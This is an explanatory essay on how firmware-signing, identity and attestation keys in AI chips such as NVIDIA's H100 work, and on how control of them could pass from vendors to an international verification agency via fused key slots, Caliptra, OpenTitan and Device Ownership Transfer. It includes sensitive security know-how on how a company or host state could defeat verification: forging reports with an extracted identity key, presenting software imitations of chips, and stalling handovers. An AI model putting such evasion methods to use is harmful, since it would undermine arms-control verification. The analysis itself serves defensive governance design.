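# Moving control of the keys in deployed AI chips from vendors to an international body

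## Which keys control an AI chip, and who holds them today?

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) sold to data centres. Before an H100 can do this arithmetic, it must run firmware, small programs that set up the hardware and determine what it will and will not do. The chip runs a piece of firmware only if NVIDIA has signed it with a key, a secret number that NVIDIA keeps. Each H100 also contains its own secret key, which it can use to sign a report on which chip it is and which firmware it is running. People elsewhere trust the report because NVIDIA vouches for the chip. A company therefore still has a good deal of control over a chip after selling it and shipping it abroad.

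Whether a regulator or an international body could take over control of AI chips already in use depends on where each key is stored and what its holder can do with it. Four parties are involved. The vendor is the company that designs the chip and holds its original keys. The maker state is the country with legal power over the vendor, as the United States has over NVIDIA. The host state is the country where the chips run. The agency is the proposed international body that would receive control.

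Interest in moving the keys comes from proposals for verified agreements on AI between states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys several of these proposals, including an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a cap on the number of operations a chip may perform, and finds that all depend on technical mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to reach enough chips. Using chips already installed would shorten that wait, if their reports could persuade people who do not trust the vendor. If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs and to check on each other through the chips' own reports, Chinese inspectors reading a report from a data centre in Texas would be relying on an American company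 that answers to the government they were inspecting.

### Signatures, certificates and fuses

A digital signature uses a private signing key and a verification key that can be shared with anyone. The signer runs the file and the signing key through a fixed procedure that produces a short number, the signature. Anyone with the file, the signature and the verification key can then run a check that passes only if the three belong together. If one bit of the file changes, the check fails, and without the signing key nobody can feasibly make a signature that passes. A vendor can therefore put its verification key into millions of chips at no risk, because the key can only check approvals.

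Older chips may not work this way. On its developer blog, NVIDIA describes the firmware check introduced with the V100, a GPU three generations before the H100, as AES authentication. AES is a cipher that uses the same secret key to create a proof and to check it, so anyone who learned that key could also approve firmware for such a chip. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by an NVIDIA engineer and a Microsoft engineer, lists public-key firmware authentication among the H100's security features.

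Signers usually sign a hash of a file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same number. The hash of a piece of firmware, taken as the chip loads it, is called a measurement. Anyone can check whether a chip is running a particular piece of firmware by comparing the chip's measurement with that firmware's hash.

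A signature proves that the holder of some key approved a file, but it doesn't identify that holder. A certificate is a signed statement that a given verification key belongs to a given person or device. The key that signed the certificate may have its own certificate, and so on up to a root certificate. The root certificate is signed with its own key, so whoever checks the chain must decide whether to accept it. A certificate stating that an identity key belongs to a genuine chip is called an endorsement.

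The chain of checks inside the chip also has to end in something that nobody can alter later. Chip designers use the boot ROM, which is the first code a chip runs and is fixed in the silicon at manufacture, and fuses, which are memory bits that can be written once and never reset. The manufacturer, or someone later if the design allows it, writes the fuses to hold values that differ from chip to chip or must not change once set. The root of trust is the part of the chip on which every later check relies and which nothing else checks. In secure boot, each stage of start-up checks the signature on the next stage before running it. In attestation, the chip signs a report on its identity, firmware and settings for someone else to judge. A chip can do one without the other, as NVIDIA's did for some years. NVIDIA's blog dates firmware authentication to the V100, and measured and attested boot only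 to Hopper, the H100's generation.

### From power-on to signed report

NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), outlines how the H100 starts, with a root of trust on the chip itself and a secure boot that admits only NVIDIA-signed firmware. Most of the detail comes from outside the company. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a team at IBM Research and Ohio State University added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source driver, intercepted calls in its closed software, extracted certificates and reports from a working H100, and compared all this with NVIDIA's patents. Their method gives a good view of what passes between the host computer and the GPU, but almost no view of what happens inside the GPU, which they had to infer.

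Three small processors on the H100 matter here: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU, and the Secure Processor, which NVIDIA labels SEC2. They start in that order, according to an NVIDIA engineer's post on the company's developer forum, which Gu and colleagues cite. The FSP's boot ROM checks the signature on the FSP's firmware before that firmware runs. Some boards also have an external root of trust, a separate controller made by Microchip, which independently checks the same firmware. A handover that covered only the keys inside the GPU would not change this second check.

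The GSP firmware loads next, and outsiders have seen this stage most closely. The driver, which is ordinary software on the host computer, unpacks two firmware images that ship with it and puts them in the host's memory. It then sends the FSP a message with the address of the first image, along with hashes, verification keys and signatures. The FSP copies the image, checks NVIDIA's signature and lets it run. That image copies the second, much larger image into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it. A forger could send a matching key and signature in the same message, so the chip must check the key against a reference that was there before the message arrived. Much of what follows depends on what that reference is and whether anyone can change it.

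It is less clear how SEC2 starts. According to the forum post, the GSP starts it, but Gu and colleagues call the sequence opaque because it takes place entirely inside the chip. The driver code suggests that on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, SEC2 can start the GSP instead, so any map of this kind holds for one generation of chips.

The signed report is part of confidential computing, a mode NVIDIA built for customers who rent cloud machines and do not trust the company operating them. In this mode, the GPU encrypts its traffic with the host and blocks the operator from accessing its protected memory. The operator selects the mode by writing a setting to a memory chip on the board and resetting the GPU. The report records which mode the GPU is in.

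According to NVIDIA's blog, the company burns a private device identity key into the fuses of each H100. Gu and colleagues describe how the GPU combines this fused secret with measurements of particular firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, which signs attestation reports. A change to that firmware therefore produces a different attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. Above it in the chain are four more certificates, for the device identity key, the NVIDIA authority that provisioned it, the chip model, and NVIDIA's root. The verifier (whoever checks the report) takes the lower two certificates from the GPU and the other three from the driver, then replaces the root with its own copy so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

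The verifier then reads the report, which contains 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the driver and the firmware stored on the board. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud say the measurements cover fuse settings (including those for debugging and for revoked firmware), the signatures of the loaded firmware, the state of the firewalls and debug interfaces, and the confidential-computing policy in force. The verifier downloads the reference values, which are files of approved measurements signed by NVIDIA, and compares them with the measurements in the report. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

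NVIDIA's public accounts differ on which processor signs the reports. The 2023 talk named the FSP, while the patents name SEC2, which Gu and colleagues believe is the only part of the chip with access to the identity key. They add that the difference doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is right for a cloud customer who already trusts NVIDIA, but an agency trying to take control of the reports would need to know which processor's firmware can access the key.

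### Four powers

These keys and services give their holders four powers that could be divided among different parties: approving code, endorsing identity, judging reports, and overriding or debugging.

Only NVIDIA can approve H100 firmware, because only it has the signing key. Within the limits of the hardware, it could use that key to add a function to every H100 or remove one, but only if operators install the update. The operator loads the driver and updates the board, and an operator who does neither keeps the old firmware. NVIDIA can also revoke old versions, a feature that Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list. Its strongest power is therefore to block other people's changes. Ansari reports a suggestion from the research organisation RAND that the H100's performance counters, which already track the chip's operations, could become a compute meter. Ansari thinks this is the weakest design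 against a determined adversary, because firmware interfaces give access to the counters. A more immediate obstacle is that NVIDIA turns off all performance counters in confidential mode, the mode built around the signed report, because they could leak a customer's work. Getting the chip to attest to a meter reading would require at least new firmware, which NVIDIA would have to sign.

NVIDIA also certifies each chip's identity, through the certificate authority at the top of the chain. The company says it keeps the public half of each chip's identity key in order to issue the certificate. Whoever controls the certificate authority could certify a key that belongs to no chip, and a program with that key could then pass for an H100 and sign any report. They could also revoke a real chip's certificate. The chip would keep computing, but verifiers that consult NVIDIA's server would reject its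 reports. The H100 itself enforces whose signature is valid for firmware, whereas the verifier holds the root certificate for reports and can replace it without touching the chip.

Customers can judge reports on their own machines, using checking tools whose source code NVIDIA has published, or they can use NVIDIA's remote service. Either way, NVIDIA supplies the reference values and the revocation status. It could make sound firmware fail the test by leaving a measurement out of its files, or make bad firmware pass by adding one. This matters most in combination with the power to approve code. If NVIDIA signed firmware that misbehaved, the hash in the report would change. A verifier with its own independent list of approved hashes would detect the change, provided the chip's unalterable code took the measurement. A verifier that downloads its list from NVIDIA would accept the firmware, because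 the new hash would be on the list.

The power to override or debug covers any means of getting around the other three. Engineers have good reasons to build such means into chips. The most common is a test port that follows the JTAG standard, which lets them stop a processor and inspect or change its state. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that JTAG access is off when the GPU is in confidential mode, but they don't say who could turn it back on or with what credential. NVIDIA probably holds this power, though this is an inference from the 2023 talk, which describes debug enablement as one of the fuse settings fixed at manufacture. Someone with access to an open debug port could alter a running chip while every firmware hash in its report stayed correct, and the only warning would be the entry for the debug interfaces.

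Gu and colleagues found a smaller unresolved issue when they read every field in the 16-megabyte window through which a host computer reaches the H100's control registers. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the fields returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, 1,042 of them (about 0.02%) still did, and public documentation does not explain them all. Reading a register is far from controlling the chip, but an inspector from a rival state would want to know what those fields are for.

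The host state has none of these keys, but it has the chips. It can unplug them, run them with confidential mode off, refuse updates, or take one to a laboratory. NVIDIA's protections cover software attacks and simple physical ones, such as a device that taps the connection between GPU and host, and the white paper puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Gu and colleagues consider opening the package to probe the circuits difficult and very likely to ruin the chip. That is a serious deterrent to a cloud company with customers to serve, but a government with thousands of H100s could accept losing many of them. If it recovered a single identity key intact, it could sign false reports in the name of a genuine chip.

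## Can the keys fused into a chip be replaced after it is sold?

The H100 must check the verification key that arrives with its firmware against a reference it already holds. In published designs for this kind of check, the reference is stored in fuses, and nobody can replace it once the factory has written and locked it. Whether an agency can still get its own key into a sold chip depends on what else the designers provided. Some chips have reserve keys, and some have blank fuses or rewritable memory that can take a new key.

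### What the fuses hold

Two open-source designs, neither of which is an AI chip, show the mechanism in more detail than NVIDIA's accounts of the H100. The CHIPS Alliance, a consortium for open-source hardware, publishes Caliptra, a root of trust that chip makers can build into larger chips. The OpenTitan project designs a complete security chip.

A verification key for ML-DSA-87, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, takes up 2,592 bytes, so Caliptra's fuses hold a 48-byte hash instead. According to the boot ROM specification in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, each firmware package carries the full keys and the signatures. At start-up, the boot ROM hashes a list that identifies the vendor's keys, compares the result with the fuses, and stops start-up if they differ. It then confirms that the key in use has not been revoked and checks the signature with it. OpenTitan writes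 the verification keys themselves into fuses.

A fuse starts as a 0, and writing it physically changes the silicon, turning it into a 1. Anyone trying to replace one 384-bit hash with another could only add 1s, so the new hash would need a 1 everywhere the old one has a 1. Each bit has a three-in-four chance of meeting that condition, so the chance for the whole hash is (3/4)^384, or about one in 10^48. Nobody could search through enough keys to find one that fits. Adding 1s at random is easy, but the result would match no key, and the chip would never start again.

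Designers therefore lock the fuses as well. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes fuses divided into partitions. A chip maker locks a partition by writing a final checking value into it, and nobody can then change any part of it, even the blank parts, for the rest of the chip's life. OpenTitan's designers had a subtler attack in mind, in which someone weakens a key without disabling it by adding 1s in a pattern that still passes the chip's error check.

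### One key and no spare

An agency cannot install its own key on a chip whose fuses hold the hash of a single key. It would have to rely on the vendor either to share its signing key or to promise to sign the firmware the agency approves. Sharing the key could not be undone, because neither party could prove that it had deleted every copy. The chip would accept firmware signed by either of them for as long as it is in use.

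PC makers have faced a similar situation involuntarily, through key leaks. Intel's Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware against a hash fused into the hardware. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes three leaks of the private keys behind such hashes. In October 2022, someone posted 6 GB of firmware material on GitHub, including five Boot Guard keys. Together with one key of another type, these affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In 2023, a ransomware group released 1.5 TB of data stolen from the PC maker MSI, including four Boot Guard keys for 116 MSI devices. In 2025, two more keys turned up in a firmware update for Clevo devices, and the researchers found 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices that used them.

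A maker whose key has leaked can create a new one, but machines already sold will reject firmware signed with the new key and keep accepting firmware signed with the leaked one. When Matrosov and Pagani scanned firmware released from 2020 to 2025, they found leaked keys still in use in 2025, even without counting the Clevo leak. They blame the fused hash, which "cannot be easily updated". Both work for Binarly, which sells firmware security tools, and they scanned only Binarly's own collection of firmware images, so the results do not show how many machines are exposed. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* reported that Intel was still investigating the MSI leak. The fuses impose the same limit however many machines are exposed. An agency that took over a chip with a single key would share that key with the vendor, much as MSI now shares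 its keys with whoever downloaded the leaked archive.

### Reserve keys and revocation bits

Designers who expect leaks give the chip several keys and a way to retire them. Caliptra's fused hash covers a list with room for four ordinary elliptic-curve keys, plus either four ML-DSA keys or 32 of an older quantum-resistant kind. A row of revocation fuses records which keys the chip should no longer accept. The CHIPS Alliance's reference fuse map goes further, with 16 slots for such hashes, each with its own revocation fuses. Chip makers write the hashes during manufacturing, but the revocation fuses can still be written after the chip is deployed.

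OpenTitan makes a similar split between the keys and the record of their state. Its *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes a chip design, Earl Grey, with four slots for elliptic-curve keys and four for quantum-resistant ones. The first key of each type is only for testing and for chips returned to the maker, which leaves three of each for normal use. The factory locks the region that holds the keys. A separate region, which records whether each slot is blank, provisioned or revoked, stays unlocked so that a slot's state can move forward after sale.

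On a chip with reserve key slots and revocation fuses, the vendor could give the agency the signing key for a reserve slot, re-sign the current firmware with that key, and then burn the revocation fuses for all the other keys. If the chip requires two signatures of different kinds, the agency needs a reserve key of each kind. The vendor has to re-sign the firmware before revoking the old keys, because revoking a key disables everything signed with it, including the firmware the chip needs at its next start.

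The vendor would have to authorise both the transfer of the reserve key and the burning of the fuses. OpenTitan requires the first updatable stage of firmware, which only the vendor can sign, to block the owner's code from writing to these fuses, since malicious code could otherwise disable the chip. Only vendor-signed code can therefore revoke a key, and the host state has to run that code on its chips. Nobody can reverse a revocation once the code has run. If a thief later obtained the agency's key and no reserve remained, the agency could not revoke that key without disabling the chip.

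This route is weak because revocation only removes keys from a list that the vendor drew up. On chips already sold, the vendor normally made the reserve keys too, and the agency would have to trust the vendor not to have kept copies. OpenTitan lets customers order chips with their own keys in these slots. An agency could do the same, but only for chips that the factory has not yet made.

OpenTitan's documents also leave some doubt about how much revoking a key after sale achieves. *Secure Boot*, an early draft, says that chips made after a leak is discovered can treat the leaked key as invalid, while chips made earlier are "not protected by this strategy". Yet the key-slot design keeps the revocation state writable after sale, apparently so that chips already in use can reject a leaked key. *Secure Boot* may be referring to attacks that happen before the key is revoked, but it doesn't explain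 the difference.

### Blank slots

The agency would be in a much better position if the chip had a blank key slot that was still writable. The agency could generate its own key pair and give out only the hash of the verification key, so no vendor employee would see the signing key. Once the chip had started successfully with firmware signed by the agency, vendor-signed code could revoke the vendor's keys. The agency's hash would stay in the fuses permanently, but a revocation fuse could disable it later, and each additional blank slot would allow one more transfer of control.

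If a chip has a slot for adding a key after sale, a host state or anyone else who can write to the slot could add their own key and then sign their own firmware. The chip therefore has to reject any write the vendor hasn't approved. OpenTitan's signatures could make that approval quite narrow, because the signer of early firmware can make a signature valid only on chips with particular identifiers or in a particular state. A vendor could then approve the change for an agreed list of chips.

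Intel already sells a chip that accepts new keys after purchase, the Agilex 7, which is a field-programmable gate array (a chip whose circuits the buyer configures). Buyers load provisioning firmware, write the hashes of their own root keys into physical fuses, and immediately reset the chip (Intel, 2023). These are owner keys, meaning verification keys that a chip's owner installs alongside or after the vendor's. The procedure does not remove any of Intel's keys, so it could give an agency some control without ending the vendor's.

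Caliptra and OpenTitan both prevent keys from being added after manufacturing, at least for the vendor keys that their boot ROMs check. The Caliptra guide assigns the writing of all 16 hash slots to manufacturing, and any slot still blank when the maker locks its partition stays blank. But the guide is advisory, and production chips can still accept writes to unlocked partitions, so a maker who didn't follow it could leave slots usable after sale. OpenTitan also stores a hash of all the key slots as a single block. Its boot ROM must check this hash before using any key, so adding a key later would stop the chip from starting.

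Free space in the fuses is not enough to make a new key work. Caliptra's reference map sets aside 32 fuse fields of 32 bytes each for the chip maker's own purposes, and the guide places them in the production stage, after manufacturing. An agency's 48-byte hash would fit across two of them. But the boot ROM does not check these fields for keys, so the hash would have no effect until the vendor wrote and signed other firmware that used it.

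Whether any current AI accelerator has a spare writable key slot is an open question. Public accounts of the H100 mention fuses for the device's identity, debug settings and revoked firmware, but they do not establish how many verification keys the chip recognises or whether the factory locked the place where it keeps them. The open-source designs cannot settle the question either, since NVIDIA may have built something different. A vendor could answer it by disclosing its fuse map, which an agency would then want to test on chips it chooses.

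### Keys in registers and flash

Some keys are never stored in fuses. Caliptra firmware carries signatures from both the vendor and the owner, and the boot ROM reads the hash of the owner's key from a register. The register loses its contents when the power goes off, so another part of the chip has to refill it at each start. An agency could become the owner without writing a fuse, but whoever controls the code or storage that fills the register could replace the agency just as easily. The reference fuse map also has a field for the owner's hash, written during manufacturing, so on some chips the register may only hold a copy of that fixed value.

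Intel also lets buyers of the Agilex 7 write key hashes to volatile "virtual" fuses instead of physical ones. Switching the chip off erases these hashes, so virtual fuses are useful for a rehearsal. They would be a poor basis for a treaty, because the host state controls the power and could erase the hashes at any time.

Flash memory keeps its contents without power and can be rewritten. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* puts manufacturing states in fuses, where they can only move forward. It puts the record of whether the chip has an owner in flash, so a chip can go from owned to unowned and back again. A change of owner goes through the vendor-signed firmware stage, using commands covered in the next section. The vendor, which OpenTitan calls the Silicon Creator, stays the same for the life of the chip.

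If a chip has only one fused key, the vendor could partly achieve this arrangement by signing a small piece of firmware that contains the agency's verification key and checks all later firmware against it. This needs no new fuses, but the operator must be willing to install the update. The vendor could also undo it by signing another version without the agency's key.

### Replacing keys on machines in use

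Windows PCs use rewritable keys. Their Secure Boot system, which checks the software that starts Windows, keeps its keys in firmware storage that authorised parties can update. According to Microsoft (2025), the PC's maker typically owns the top key, called the Platform Key, which controls a second set of keys. Microsoft holds one of the keys in that set. Anyone with a key in the second set can change the lists of signers that the PC accepts or rejects.

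In 2024, Binarly found that some finished PCs had shipped with a test Platform Key labelled "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK", whose private half had leaked the year before. About 10% of the firmware in Binarly's collection was affected. Unlike MSI's fused hashes, this key could be replaced. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, advised owners to update their firmware and pointed to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that installs a new Platform Key. The share of affected firmware in Binarly's collection fell sharply after the disclosure, but this reflects the firmware that makers released and is weak evidence of how many owners repaired older machines.

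Microsoft planned its own replacement, which was much larger. Three of its Secure Boot certificates dated from 2011, and Windows devices made since 2012 may carry them. Two expired on 24 and 27 June 2026, and the third, which covers the Windows boot loader, on 19 October. Microsoft had issued replacements in 2023 and could deliver them through Windows Update. It reports that the vast majority of PCs install them automatically, although some need new firmware from their maker first and others must wait because of known faults.

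The June dates passed without mass outages, according to Volny's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026*. This is only weak evidence that the rollout succeeded, because a PC without the new certificates still starts and loses access only to new protections for the start-up process. Microsoft has not published how many PCs lack the certificates, and in September it was still extending the automatic rollout to more models.

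When the replacement failed, a particular manufacturer's firmware was often the cause. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) reports that one tester found some MSI boards ignored the update while still showing Secure Boot as enabled, and almost every ASRock system he checked needed a manual key reset. He replaced one ASRock board because he could not repair it. Windows Central's *A recent HP laptop BIOS bug is leaving high-end Windows 11 PCs* reports that HP released faulty firmware in April 2026 that trapped some business PCs in a loop of requests for their disk-encryption recovery key. HP warned that the new certificates might not install properly on those machines. Data centres also had trouble, and Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* calls for fixing one virtual machine fault on both the host server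 and the guest machine.

Replacing keys on AI chips should be easier to engineer than Microsoft's update, because an agency would face far fewer models and professional operators would do the work. But Microsoft was renewing its own authority with the help of PC makers, and most owners had no reason to object. A host state might have strong reasons to delay an update that gave a foreign body power over its chips, and it could blame the delay on faults like those HP and ASRock owners actually had.

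Installing a new key also does not remove the old one. According to Infobae's *Un software espía infectó equipos con Windows que tenían todas las actualizaciones* (2026), PCs continue to trust the expired 2011 boot-loader certificate until an administrator revokes it by hand. Revoking it before the new certificate is installed may prevent the PC from starting. On every chip, an agency would likewise have to install its own key and confirm that firmware signed with it runs before revoking the vendor's key. Owners can often fix a PC by resetting its keys, but the mistake would be permanent on a chip with fused revocation bits.

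## How do existing protocols hand a chip to a new owner?

Some chips let a buyer add its own keys while the vendor's keys stay in the fuses. Two published protocols describe how to transfer control of the added keys. An agency could use either one without rewriting the fuses that hold vendor keys. The protocols differ in who must consent and whether the vendor can undo the transfer.

"Owner" has a special meaning in these protocols. *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne, 2018) defines the owner of a device's firmware as the party that controls what firmware may run on it. That party need not have bought the device or ever held it. The IBM paper is about ordinary supply chains, but the definition also suits an agency. A cloud company could buy 10,000 chips, keep them in its own building, and still not own them in this sense.

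### OpenTitan's handover

In OpenTitan, the vendor signs the early stages of firmware and the owner signs everything that runs after them. The owner has separate keys for signing code, unlocking the chip, and endorsing the next owner. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the current owner begins the handover by erasing any secrets it has left on the chip and restarting it with a signed request to unlock. The signature covers a nonce, a random number the chip generated when this owner took over, so a request made for one chip will not work on another. Unlocking prepares the chip to accept someone else's keys but does not remove the current owner's.

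The new owner generates its keys on any equipment and sends the public keys to the current owner or the vendor, either of whom can endorse them by signing. At the next restart, the vendor-signed firmware checks the endorsement against the current owner's endorsing key or a vendor key, depending on who signed. The endorser can limit its approval to particular chips, as signers of early firmware can.

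The chip has two slots in flash memory for owner records. The firmware writes the new owner's keys into the free slot and then adds a serial number one higher than the current owner's. A record without a number does not count, so the old owner stays in place if the power fails halfway through. Each record also has a check value, which the firmware computes with a secret that only the vendor-signed stages can read, so it can detect a record that someone has edited directly in flash.

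The firmware also erases the old owner's flash pages and generates a new random owner secret. The chip derives its owner identity key from this secret, so the new owner's reports rely on a key that did not exist before the handover.

The old owner's keys stay on the chip until the new owner shows that its own keys work. The chip restarts with code signed by the new owner, and if that code passes the signature check, the chip disables the old keys and locks itself to the new owner. If the new keys were damaged or altered on the way, the chip stays unlocked and the parties can try again.

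The vendor can endorse a new owner, but it cannot unlock a chip that already has one. OpenTitan therefore calls it vital that an owner unlock a chip before sending it back to the vendor for resale. If an agency owned and locked a chip, the vendor could not use this protocol to give the chip to anyone else. Nor could it give the agency a chip whose current owner refused to unlock it. On some models, the vendor can turn off ownership transfer and put the owner's keys in its own signed firmware. An agency would then need the vendor's signature to become the owner.

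OpenTitan also publishes a draft design for the firmware that carries out the transfer, which aims to let owners transfer chips "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer". The vendor no longer endorses the new owner. Instead, the current owner can name its successor in the unlock command, and the chip then rejects everyone else. This prevents the vendor from endorsing a different owner while the chip is unlocked, which the published specification allows. After its code has started, the new owner also has to sign a separate command to complete the transfer.

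In the draft, owners can choose a setting that stops the unlock key from transferring the chip to anyone else. An agency could use this setting to make a stolen unlock key much less dangerous, and could later lift the restriction with its more closely guarded owner key. The vendor still has two roles. Its signed firmware enforces all these rules, and if a chip has no valid owner, it enters a recovery state and only the company that configured that chip model can recover it.

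### Device Ownership Transfer

The Open Compute Project, through which companies share designs for data-centre hardware, has a different protocol called Device Ownership Transfer. Hillier and Zhang, both of NVIDIA, drafted it for owners who want to be sure their devices run only firmware they have approved. They rejected earlier proposals in which the vendor authorised each new owner, because that would be too cumbersome for data centres with very many devices.

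In this protocol, firmware must carry a signature from the owner's key in addition to one from the vendor's key. If the vendor also requires its own signature, an agency holding the owner's key could block firmware but could not make the chip run anything the vendor had not signed.

An owner has two key pairs. The code key approves firmware, and the lock key controls any later change of ownership. A device is always in one of four states:

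- Uninitialised: no owner key is present, and the device relies on the vendor's keys.
- Volatile: the owner's code key is active but disappears when the power goes off.
- Locked: both keys survive a loss of power, and any change needs the lock key's approval.
- Disabled: only the lock key is present, so the vendor's keys govern firmware and nobody can install a code key without the owner's approval.

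An install command puts a code key on an uninitialised device. The owner then makes the keys permanent by sending a lock command signed with the lock key. A rotate command, also signed with the lock key, replaces the code key. To unlock a device, the owner asks it for a challenge value, signs the value with the lock key and sends back the signed value. The device then returns to the volatile state and loses the code key the next time it loses power. An override command, signed by the vendor, returns a locked or disabled device directly to the uninitialised state.

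The install command needs no signature, so whoever reaches an uninitialised device first can become its owner, an approach known as trust on first use. Hillier and Zhang accept that a thief or a hacked server might take ownership first, and rely on attestation to reveal the wrong key and on recovery commands to remove it. On a typical server, the install command would come from the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to manage the machine. An agency that used this approach would have to trust whoever ran those controllers.

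Different parties can also hold the two keys. For rented machines, Hillier and Zhang sketch an arrangement where the tenant holds the code key and the machine's owner holds the lock key. An agency could similarly have a technical office approve firmware updates with the code key, and guard the lock key more closely so that it could be used to replace the office's key if necessary.

CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* explains how Caliptra implements the protocol without writing the owner's keys into fuses. The chip saves the keys in ordinary flash memory, together with a check value computed with a secret key. It derives this secret key from a secret unique to the chip and the number of fuse bits it has burned. Each lock or unlock burns one more bit, so the chip has a locked-in owner only when the total is odd. Once the total changes, the old flash record fails its check, so nobody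 can restore a previous owner by copying the record back.

### Do AI accelerators support it?

NVIDIA has written software for managing ownership transfer. NVIDIA's *nsm firmware cmd* (2023), a source file for a command-line tool, includes a command that sends a device a code key, a lock key and a minimum firmware version. It also lists "DOT", the protocol's abbreviation, among the ways a device's firmware can be signed. Some NVIDIA device therefore probably accepts owner keys, but the code doesn't name one, so it is unclear whether the H100 or any other accelerator on sale supports the protocol.

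Which component accepted the keys would also matter. Part of the NVIDIA tool reads the status of what the code calls an "erot", probably an external root of trust like the separate controller on some H100 boards. If only that controller required the agency's countersignature, the GPU would still accept anything NVIDIA had signed, and a host state that could bypass the controller would avoid the agency's check.

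The same file has a command named "bypass", which takes no key or signature. Its name suggests that it lets a device continue without an owner's key, but the code does not show when a device would accept it. An agency would need NVIDIA to explain this before relying on the install command.

The tool's code also gives some evidence about reserve keys. The tool can read which verification keys a component's fuses mark as trusted or revoked. After a separate command permits irreversible changes, it can revoke more keys. Some NVIDIA components therefore probably recognise several fused keys, though the code does not show who holds the matching signing keys.

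### Moving 10,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 accelerators, each with a root of trust that follows one of these protocols, and its government has agreed to make the agency the owner of the chips.

Under OpenTitan's draft design, the company signs 10,000 unlock commands, one for each chip, because each command must include that chip's identifier and current nonce. Each command also names the agency as the next owner. The agency signs one configuration, which can serve every chip, and one firmware image. The chip generates a new nonce after each accepted command, so the agency cannot prepare its 10,000 activation commands in advance and has to sign them during the transfer. Partly for this reason, OpenTitan gives the owner a separate activation key, which can be online while the main owner key stays offline.

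Device Ownership Transfer needs far fewer signatures if the chips are unclaimed. The agency countersigns the firmware once and signs one lock command for all the chips, because that signature covers only the two public keys and the unlocking method, all of which can be the same for every chip. The company's management controllers carry out the remaining steps. If the company has already locked the chips with its own keys, it must first sign an unlock for each chip and then cut the power to clear its old code key. Rotating the code key would be quicker, but the company would still hold the lock key and could replace the agency's code key at any time.

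| | OpenTitan draft | Device Ownership Transfer, unclaimed chips | Device Ownership Transfer, chips locked by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's signatures | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000, if each chip issues its own challenge |
| Agency's signatures | 10,002 | 2 | 2 |
| Restarts per chip | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Fuse bits burned per chip | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The restarts and fuse bits given for Device Ownership Transfer are those of Caliptra's version. The signature counts assume one firmware image with one signature, and the vendor signs nothing new in any of the three cases. An owner can base unlocking on a random challenge, a fixed value for each chip, or one fixed value for all chips. If all chips share one value, a single signature would unlock the whole fleet, and anyone who obtained a copy of it could unlock every chip still locked with the same key.

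These numbers are small for computers, but all the restarts depend on the company. It could delay them, or it could first use up the limited number of fuse bits that a Caliptra chip has for changes of ownership. If the company locked and unlocked a chip with its own keys until no bits remained, the chip could never be locked to the agency. The agency should check the remaining bits before it counts a chip as transferred.

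### What the agency would learn from reports

If the handover of an OpenTitan chip stops partway, the chip reports that it is unlocked but does not name an owner. Its attestation may also be limited in this state. Under the draft design, a chip that finds no valid firmware from the new owner keeps booting the old owner's firmware. A company could therefore stall the handover and keep using the chip, and the agency would know only that the handover was incomplete. An agreement would need a deadline after which unlocked chips count as violations.

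After activation, the chip issues its reports under the new owner identity. In OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the identity that the vendor gave the chip at manufacture certifies the new one, and the owner's authority can certify it too. The agency could then recognise its chips by its own certificate, but it would still rely on the vendor to vouch that each chip is genuine.

Reports matter even more under Device Ownership Transfer because the install command is unsigned, so the company could install its own keys and tell the agency that it had installed the agency's. Hillier and Zhang recommend, but do not require, that signed reports include hashes of both owner keys, the ownership state, the code key that approved the running firmware, and the firmware's measurements. A separate command returns the state and the key hashes directly, but its listed outputs do not include a signature,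 so a dishonest management controller could change the answer on its way to the agency. If a chip's signed reports lacked the recommended entries, the agency would have no good way to tell its own keys from the company's.

Even correct reports would not prove that the agency was communicating with real chips. Palmer and colleagues warn that, when a device joins an organisation for the first time, the party registering it may not be able to tell real hardware from a software copy. The company could offer 9,000 real accelerators and 1,000 programs imitating them, and keep 1,000 real chips outside the agreement. To detect this, the agency would need the vendor's endorsements, its own inspections, or both.

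### The vendor's override

OpenTitan gives the vendor no command to unlock an owned chip. Device Ownership Transfer does, because owners lose keys and send locked devices back for repair. If NVIDIA used this command on a chip that followed Device Ownership Transfer, it would remove the agency's keys, and the chip would again run firmware signed only by NVIDIA.

In Caliptra's version, the vendor would need help from whoever has the chip. The chip accepts the override in a recovery mode, which it enters when the ownership record in flash is damaged or missing. CHIPS Alliance does not assume that this flash memory is secure, so the company could damage the record on purpose. The chip then issues a random challenge through the server's management controller, and the vendor has to sign it. The vendor would have to repeat this exchange for each of the 10,000 chips.

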